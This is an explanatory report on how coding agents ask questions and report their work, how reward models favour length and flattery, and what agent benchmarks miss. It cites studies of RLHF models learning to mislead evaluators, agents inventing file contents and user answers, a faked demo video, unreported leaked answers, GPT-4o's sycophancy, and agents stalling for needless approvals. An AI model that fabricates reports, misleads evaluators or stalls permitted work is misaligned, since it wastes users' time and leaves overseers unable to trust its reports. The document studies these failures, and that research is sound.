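Simulated users answer at once and never lose patience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how real users worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026.

The median turn in this work, from when Claude started until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. In the autumn, that threshold was under 25 minutes.

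Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Those with 750 sessions let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Anthropic suggests that newcomers check every action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Users can only supervise this way if progress updates show them what the agent plans to do.

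Claude stopped to ask more often as tasks got harder, over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex ones it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to a summary of the study reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The commonest reasons on each side were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
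|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
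| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked first in some of these cases. Since users interrupted only 5 to 9% of turns, such cases made up at most about 3% of turns. But this figure excludes wrong guesses that users didn't notice in time, which matter most when an agent works overnight.

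The study is a better guide than the benchmarks to how often Claude asked, but not to whether it asked well. Another copy of Claude sorted the reasons, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations because of privacy restrictions. Anthropic warns that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions, and that a planning feature in the product may have affected the figures. The company also says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these habits are partly by design.

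### Silence, early stops and too much caution

Anthropic's guides to its newer models describe agents that ask too little and agents that ask too much, and sometimes the same model does both. Fable 5.1 sends fewer updates than Fable 5, especially at higher effort settings and over long chains of tool calls, when the user has the most to keep track of. But on complex unattended jobs, it sometimes stops to announce its next step or to ask "Shall I apply this?" about something the user has already requested, and doesn't continue until the user writes "go ahead".

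In its guide, Anthropic recommends telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. The same instruction tells the model to go ahead with anything reversible that follows from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Much of the effect comes from the sentence about the absent user. Anthropic warns that the instruction can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, but the guide gives no figures for either effect.

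When the user is asleep, asking less about ambiguous requests is mostly correct, because waiting for an answer would delay the work so long that a reversible guess is nearly always better. It is a mistake for a developer to keep the instruction to ask less when the user is at their desk and would answer in a minute.

A second recommended instruction, similar to the rule above, is for the model to make routine decisions itself and check with the user only when different readings of the request would lead to substantially different work. If a question comes up partway, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Then it should state an assumption, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, in which case it should ask.

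The order of these steps conflicts with the advice drawn from Wang and colleagues' model, which is to ask early and work while waiting, probably because the two assume different harnesses. If a question ends the agent's turn, asking early stops all the work, so the question should come last. But an agent that can keep working after it asks should ask early, so that the user has time to answer in the meantime.

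Fable 5.2 has both problems. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, it sometimes stops partway through a long task, more often at low and medium effort. It may list the steps it hasn't done, offer to carry on, or halt at a routine problem such as a timeout. The guide's section "Keep caution from piling up" advises developers whose agents request approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Another section covers long turns that look silent to the user.

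An agent shouldn't need to stop often to be cautious about irreversible actions. In Anthropic's field study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public API appeared to be irreversible. An agent that stops much more often than that is usually stopping before actions the user could undo.

### Pair programming and overnight work

Even when the request, the model and the chance of error are the same, whether an agent should ask a question depends on how long the user takes to answer. Suppose each interruption takes five minutes of the user's concentration, and a wrong guess still takes 120 minutes to redo. In pair programming, where the user answers in one minute, a question takes six minutes in total, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. If the user is busy elsewhere and takes 10 minutes to answer, the threshold is 12.5%. Overnight, if the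 agent has to stop and wait, it should not ask about work that it can redo, however likely a wrong guess is, because the wait would be longer than the redo.

A model that always works as if the engineer were away for the night will guess at the 30% doubt even when she is sitting next to it, which loses 36 minutes on average to save six. If it always works as if she were at the next desk, it will stop at the first small doubt overnight, and she will find in the morning that it has done nothing since ten past eight.

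How useful updates are also depends on whether anyone is reading them. A line every few minutes helps someone who is watching and might object. When the agent runs overnight, nobody reads those lines, so the engineer needs a final report that makes sense without them.

The request "fix the double charges" doesn't show whether anyone is there to answer questions, so the user or the harness has to give the model that information, and preferably also when the user will be back. Training may not teach the model how to handle a user's absence. In the joint-reward experiment, the agent trained with a simulated user who was always available, so it never had to learn what to do when an answer would take eight hours.

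For the payment repair, the easiest time to ask questions was before the engineer went home. The agent could have read the code for a few minutes, then asked her everything that might matter later, including whether to refund customers if it found that any had paid twice. She could have answered that in a sentence. By two in the morning, the agent's only good option was to leave the money where it was.

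## Why rewarding approval does not guarantee clear reports

If training ignores the final report, rewarding the reports people prefer can help. Most judges would pick the plain overnight report, so an agent trained on many such choices should stop writing "R2 blocked on you". But people also like reports for reasons that have little to do with clarity, and they often can't tell whether a report is true.

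### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, and people can't read that many reports. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores.

A reward model takes a request $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a single number, $R(x,y)$. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

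$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

If the plain report scores 1.5 and the shorthand one 0.5, the formula predicts that 73% of judges will choose the plain one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability the formula gives to the choices people made.

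The reward model is trained on the judges' choices, without their reasons. Suppose judges pick the longer of two reports 62% of the time, perhaps because longer reports often contain more of what they wanted. A reward model that has learned to distinguish reports only by length fits these choices best by scoring the longer one $\ln(62/38) \approx 0.49$ higher. It adds this bonus every time, even though judges preferred the shorter report in 38% of cases, which gives the agent a constant incentive to write more.

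### Length and other shortcuts

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from answer length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences and compared each one with its starting model. They then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that judges preferred the trained model to the starting one.

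| Source of the preferences | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing long answers (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical answers (StackExchange) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Machine-made preferences about dialogues (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

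A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens per answer. The model trained with the learned reward wrote answers nearly twice as long, and its win rate was two points higher.

The judges in this comparison were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But length alone did not ensure a win. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented padding and made more descriptive writing the easiest way to lengthen answers.

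They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The reward model trained on this data predicted people's choices correctly only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and close to guessing, so the original model had apparently relied mostly on length.

Those models are old and small, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests preference models with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and the exclamation mark in "Sure!" to the list. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on a benchmark where the better answer has the less attractive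 style. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) still tests for length, formatting and assertiveness. One of its tests uses cases where people preferred the shorter answer, which shows that human judges don't always favor length.

Jargon matters most for agents' reports. If a reward model gives extra credit for technical language, training on approval could encourage the jargon it was supposed to remove.

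Longer answers can also score higher when a grader works from a checklist, because they have more chances to mention each item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

Correcting a reward's bias toward long answers has side effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far and make models worse. It proposes the narrower goal that extra words alone should never make a wrong answer beat a right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a developer suppresses one shortcut, training shifts to others that also tend to win comparisons. After a correction for length, the most likely substitutes are flattery and expressed confidence. For example,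 a tired engineer would welcome the report "All fixed and fully tested" because it is short and confident.

### When evaluators approve of wrong answers

A convincing but false report does more damage than a padded one that wastes the reader's time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch.

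In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

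For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot, people had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

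| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. With one of the reading rewards, evaluators did worse than chance. They did not put in less effort. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the later model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

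The trained reading models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed its errors. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was organised clearly enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

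The programming result is less relevant to approval than the reading results, because its reward was a weak automatic check. But training on a reward that did not measure readability produced less readable work. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

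The models had 7 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how often a 2026 agent misleads anyone. But its evaluators had the passage or could run the program, which gave them one advantage over the engineer, who has only a message and a morning's worth of other work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model showed a related failure the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

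OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

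The tests before release also relied heavily on approval. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes, so it was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. A thumbs-down is also useful, since it usually means that something went wrong. Part of the problem is timing. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post about the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An overnight report has the same problem, because the engineer might press thumbs-up at breakfast and find out a week later that the repair fails on the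 bank's live system.

### Liked, understood and true

A report can be liked, understood or true without being all three. Suppose the agent had written, "Great news, the payment bug is completely fixed! You were right to suspect the retries." Many people would like this message, but it leaves out the 212 customers who are still owed money, so the engineer wouldn't know that she has a decision to make.

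Suppose the agent had instead written, "I fixed the fault and tested the repair on the bank's live system. 212 customers paid twice. Should I refund them?" She would understand this message, but if the agent never ran the live test, it would give her a false reason to think the repair was safe. The original "Live n/t" was true but hard to understand.

The engineer can say whether she likes a report. To check whether she understood it, someone has to ask her what the agent did and compare her answer with the record. To check whether the report is true, someone has to compare it with the record.

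A judge who sees only the report can't check it against what the agent did. If two rollouts end with "The test passed 50 times" and only one agent ran the test, any score based on the text alone will be the same for both, so training can't favour the honest rollout. The judge may catch a claim that contradicts itself or sounds impossible, but can't tell a plausible false claim from a true one.

The incentive is worse when the truth is disappointing. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a report that claims a successful live test and 0.7 to one that admits there wasn't any. An agent that skipped the test then earns 0.2 more by lying. If the judge checks the claim against the agent's command log in a fraction $c$ of cases, and gives 0 if the claim is false, the lie earns $0.9(1-c)$ on average. In this example, a developer could remove the incentive to lie by checking just over 22% of reports, provided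 the log shows whether the claim is true.

### Reports of work that nobody did

Agents do make false reports of this kind. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool is broken. Instead of reporting the failure, it makes up the file's contents and saves them as if it had downloaded them. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* covers an analysis by the phone maker Oppo's AI team of around 1,000 reports from research agents, in which nearly 20% of the errors were invented but plausible content. One system gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, a figure that wasn't public.

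The best figures for ordinary coding come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research group Transluce. It covers 8,600 real sessions, and most of the published rates are for SWE-chat, a public collection. Claude Opus 5 compared what the agent told the user with the commands and output in the transcript, and GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged every case Opus had rated severe. The agent severely oversold its work in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

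In one of those cases, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design. Its question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a tidy summary. The user replied that they were "really confused" about where the answers had come from, but a less alert user might have built on the invented answers.

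The 1.8% figure does not include milder exaggeration, and the researchers warn that omissions are harder to detect than false statements. For example, a judge has to read the whole transcript to notice that a required review never happened.

Developers' own tests try to provoke false reports, so their rates are higher than a user would normally see. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic selected coding transcripts from earlier training runs. Each transcript contained failed tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions, and ended with a summary that misled the user. Anthropic then presented each transcript to another model as that model's own work and asked for a summary, sometimes opening with praise. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's review of the card, gives the rates as 65.2% for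 Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The improvement is large, but Anthropic notes that these transcripts are shorter than those in which it has seen similar failures in real use. In a different test, models worked on problems whose answers had leaked into files they weren't supposed to use. Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about 25% of the affected episodes, even when instructed to report it. When asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models nearly always disclosed what they had seen. An engineer can therefore usually find out about a leak by asking, but she needs a reason to suspect one first.

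Mythos 5 noticed that a script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. It warned the user that this skewed the averages, but called it a "convention" and left it in place. Opus 4.8 corrected the same fault and explained the change. Both reports were accurate, but a hurried reader of Mythos 5's report could easily miss that the script was wrong.

OpenAI's tests also show progress. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims about finished work or checks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting and left out the standard instructions against deception that OpenAI includes in its own products.

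Ronacher could hardly follow Astra's work, but Astra described its work more truthfully in these tests than its predecessor did. A developer can evidently make reports more truthful without making them easy to read.

None of these tests shows that training on approval caused the false reports. An agent rewarded by a weak automatic check might also learn to announce success too early. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence about the cause, but it used much smaller models.

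Part of the remedy may be simple. According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5, one instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in the company's tests. Anthropic has developers tell the model to compare each claim with a tool result from the same session before reporting it, to say explicitly what it hasn't verified, and to include the output when tests fail. This probably works because the agent can check its claims against evidence that a judge with only the report can't see. For example, the agent's prompt normally shows whether the 50 test runs took place.

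### Judges who have to use the report

Despite these failures, training on human judgements could still work. It may work better if judges have to use the report for a task instead of saying how much they like it.

A developer could give an engineer five minutes with the overnight report, then ask her what caused the double charges, what the agent hasn't tested and what it needs her to decide. Other people or a program would grade her answers against the command log. The shorthand report would score poorly because she couldn't explain "R2", and the cheerful one because it never mentioned the refunds. A report that made a clear but false claim about a live test would also score poorly, because she would repeat the claim and get the answer wrong.

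The Bradley–Terry formula works just as well with this kind of data. The winner of each pair would be the report whose readers answered more questions correctly, rather than the one readers preferred. The reward model might still learn shortcuts, but a confident-sounding report would no longer win unless its readers also gave more correct answers.

Another exercise is to hide a mistake in the work and ask the evaluator to find it with the report's help. The choice of reward matters here. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the rewards were stand-ins for approval, so a wrong program that fooled people was a success. If the reward instead depended on whether the evaluator reached the right verdict, a wrong program would earn it only if the evaluator rejected it, and tangled code that hid the fault would go unrewarded. This is close to rewarding what Wang, Yang and colleagues call verifiability.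 Training for legibility with a second model as the checker uses a similar idea.

A reward based on how well a judge can answer questions after reading a report has to be combined with a reward for completing the task. Otherwise, an agent could score well by breaking the payment system and clearly explaining that it had. Someone also has to establish the right answers, and judges take much longer to study a report and answer questions than to click on the report they prefer. Developers could use this method for a small sample and quicker preference ratings for the rest, though those ratings would bring back some of the biases that come from rewarding approval.

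The GPT-4o episode offers modest support for judging by use. Testers who had worked with the model for a long time sensed that something was wrong, while the quick ratings looked fine. But even the testers mostly noticed its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

The questions also have to come from the record of the work, and the agent shouldn't know them in advance. If the developer writes the questions from the report instead, a report that leaves out the 212 customers can still get full marks, because no question will mention them.

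## What benchmarks of agents measure and leave out

The best-known benchmarks of coding agents only run tests on the agent's code. Measuring whether people understand an agent's reports requires finding people to read them, which costs much more than running tests.

### How a benchmark scores a run

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from faults that programmers reported and repaired in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent receives the original report and the code from before the repair, and tries to fix the fault. Its code is then run against two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The agent never sees the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass.

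OpenAI and a group of software engineers later selected 500 tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. A harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks. Each comes with written requirements as well as a description of the problem, according to *RealSWE* (2026). Claude Fable 5 solves 80% of these tasks.

Suppose somebody turned the payment fault into a task of this kind. The written requirements would specify that the fix belongs in the current payment code and that a repeated charge must keep its reference number. The hidden tests would simulate a slow bank and count the charges. When the agent stopped, the tests would run on its code, and nobody would read its final report.

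As with a training reward based only on the tests, the score would not depend on whether the report was clear or true. It also would not depend on whether the agent sent an update every half hour or nothing for ten hours. The agent would have no reason to ask whether to patch the old code or finish the new service, because the requirements specify which, or to ask about refunds, because a test environment has no customers.

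Engineers' real requests to coding agents differ from benchmark tasks. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 sessions in which engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but only about 45% of the engineers' messages. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change or review one. The first message in a session averaged about 31 words. But half of the sessions contained only one message, so a benchmark with a single request can be realistic.

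When a benchmark request leaves something out, the agent can't ask about it. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the request. A human colleague could ask what to call the function or rename it after a review, but the agent has to guess the name or remember it from training. All the leading models that OpenAI probed had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions.

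### How scores can steer development

Benchmark scores can shape a model even if the company never trains it on the benchmark. Suppose a company has two candidate versions of a model. One solves 78% of the tasks and writes plain reports, while the other solves 80% and writes shorthand. If staff choose by benchmark score, they will release the second, even though training never rewarded shorthand. Companies make many such choices, about training data and settings as well as finished models.

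There is good evidence that companies pay attention to these scores. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", and it tracks this kind of progress as part of its Preparedness Framework, its process for managing severe risks. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper on coding agents that training on automatically checked tasks reinforces this exclusive focus on solving tasks.

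While working on a SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning text, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model evidently had some idea of how its work would be scored. It may have learned this from similar training tasks or from text about SWE-bench.

None of this shows that a company rejected a model that wrote more clearly because it scored lower on benchmarks. Altman admitted that OpenAI put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, which fits the theory, but he didn't mention benchmarks.

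### Tests with simulated users

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") instead gives the agent somebody to talk to. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's rules. A run succeeds if the final database exactly matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required text, such as an amount. The text requirement checks only a small part of communication, because a cryptic message with the right amount in it would meet it.

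Two studies replaced the simulated customers with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best of them.

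Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, and they tended to give all their details at once, where a person might just say that they needed help with a return.

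In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that plays the customer can change an agent's score by almost nine points. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

The simulators didn't always make a task easier. Seshadri and colleagues also tested 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had solved in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of this, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row has often been unlucky, but it probably doesn't explain a rise from zero to 31%. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular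 English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that can't be measured by a benchmark with one uniformly polite customer.

Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which assistants appeared to perform worse with simulators trained on real users' conversations, supposedly because these simulators behaved more like people. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with a simulator of this type, but they attributed it to the model's trouble following its role, as it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. When they prompted a simulator to behave more like a person, it became less realistic overall. They recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

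Newer coding benchmarks also include a user. Slinko and colleagues list several from 2026, including HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, and SWE-Touch, in which the user also edits the code. These can test how an agent reacts to feedback, but their results depend on how the simulated user behaves and vary more between runs. The checks against real people on τ-bench may not apply to these benchmarks, because a programmer discussing code behaves differently from a customer returning a purchase.

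### Scoring the conversation itself

Even with a perfect simulator, a task-completion score wouldn't measure how well the agent communicated. Zhou and colleagues asked the human customers after each conversation how it had gone. The customers said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the runs τ-bench marked as successes. They rated the agent's efficiency and overall quality nearly the same whether τ-bench had marked the run as a success or a failure.

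The customers' judgments weren't always correct, because they couldn't inspect the database. An agent that confidently reported a refund it never made could have convinced them. The comparison shows that the automatic score and the customers' opinions measure different things, so a benchmark would need to report both.

A language model could rate the conversations more cheaply, but when Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall quality by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

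Slinko and colleagues evaluated agents' answers without simulating a user or relying on opinion. They took 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, split each request into three messages and added questions about how the code works. The agent received the messages in a fixed order, and a model compared the agent's answers with reference answers that the researchers had checked by running code. Four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the questions correctly. Splitting the requests roughly doubled the cost of a run but didn't consistently change how many tasks the agents solved.

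This gives each agent a separate score for explaining code accurately, which a normal benchmark lacks. The tests of vague requests described earlier do something similar for the questions agents ask. But an answer can match the reference and still be hard for an engineer to follow, and a message written in advance can't reflect what the agent has just done.

### The case for human-centred agents

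Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that researchers should change what they are trying to improve, because agents now write code well enough that the main obstacle is whether people can understand, trust and work with them. Scoring an agent by whether it passes a set of tests reduces everything about the communication to what they call "a single bit". They also found that leading models' correct solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks were consistently longer than the human repairs. The extra length doesn't lower the benchmark score, but it gives a reviewer more to read.

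They propose four measures. The verifiability of an agent's work was introduced at the start, and the others are:

- **Task alignment** compares what the user wanted with what the agent took the request to mean.
- **Steerability** measures whether the agent changes course correctly when a user intervenes partway through.
- **Adaptability** measures how much the agent improves over repeated sessions, for example by remembering a user's preferences.

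These measures are easier to define than to compute. For task alignment, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the wording of written descriptions of the two intentions, or using a similar measure. But "repair the current payment code" and "replace the current payment code" share most of their words and describe very different jobs. The measures also require data on what people intend, how they judge results and when they intervene, and Wang and colleagues concede that open research doesn't have enough of it.

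Critics can reply that success at working alone is easier to measure and is often what customers are paying for. A shop that is charging people twice needs the fault repaired, and a clear report of a failed repair is no use to it. Wang and colleagues answer a version of this objection, that researchers should improve capabilities first and leave the rest to product teams. They argue that better collaborators "will not emerge for free", and point out that training on human preferences turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. They also answer the objection that studies with people cost too much, suggesting that researchers use simulated users and automatic measures of code readability. The τ-bench results weaken the case for simulated users, and measures of code readability don't assess an agent's reports.

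A more radical reply, from *The End of Code Review* (2026), is that agents can replace human inspection, so people won't need to read an agent's work at all. Its most direct evidence is rising SWE-bench scores. Using those scores as evidence assumes that code is acceptable if it passes the tests, which is the point in dispute.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer is comfortable releasing agents' code without human review if it is tested as thoroughly as code was at a former employer. The programmer spent a decade at that company, which designed processors and did not review code by default. Instead, it ran tests day and night on around 1,000 machines, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

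But the same essay describes asking an agent to find which change introduced a bug. The agent named one and made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. The writer was suspicious, repeated the test by hand and found that the agent had faked the demonstration in an artificial browser. Thorough tests can reduce how much code people have to read, but somebody still has to decide what to build and whether to believe the agent about anything the tests don't cover.

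### Counting the user's time

Task success and communication both affect how much of the user's time a job takes, so a benchmark could measure that time directly:

$$T = S + R + C + (1-p)\,F$$

The user spends time $S$ specifying the task, $R$ reading the agent's messages, and $C$ checking the work. The agent succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure takes the user $F$ minutes to repair.

Suppose two agents need equally long instructions, so $S$ doesn't affect the comparison, and each failure adds 120 minutes. The first agent succeeds more often, but its reports are hard to follow.

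| Agent | Success | Reading and checking | Average repair time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to follow | 90% | 45 minutes | 12 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Clear | 80% | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |

A normal benchmark would score the first agent ten points higher, yet the second saves its user 18 minutes per task. If each failure took up more than 300 minutes of the user's time, the first agent would be the better choice despite its poor reports.

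The example also assumes that the user catches every failure, and quick reading saves time only if the reports are true. Suppose the second agent's reports are readable but hide half of its failures, and each hidden failure adds 600 minutes when it surfaces later. The agent's average rises to 87 minutes, with 15 for reading and checking, 12 for the failures the user catches and 60 for the ones she misses.

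Checking agents' work already takes up a noticeable part of the time they save. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more revisions, so output rose by less than coding productivity. Better reports from agents might shorten these reviews, but the reviews may also have taken longer because the code was worse or the changes were larger. The study's main results don't separate these causes.

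### Developers' time and maintainers' verdicts

In early 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how AI affects developers' time. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and allowed AI tools on a random selection of tasks. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and misjudged its effect by an average of 40 percentage points.

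That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers an estimated 18% less time and the 47 new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Time was also hard to record because people worked on something else while their agents ran, which would be a problem for any benchmark that measures human time.

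METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier developers had been, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

None of these figures measures the effect of communication, because the experiments compared working with AI to working without it. A developer could lose time to a confusing message, a wrong repair or waiting, and no experiment gave some developers the same AI work with a clearer report for comparison.

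Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), examined whether software projects would accept AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They also reviewed some of the original human repairs, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much reviewers' judgments vary. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

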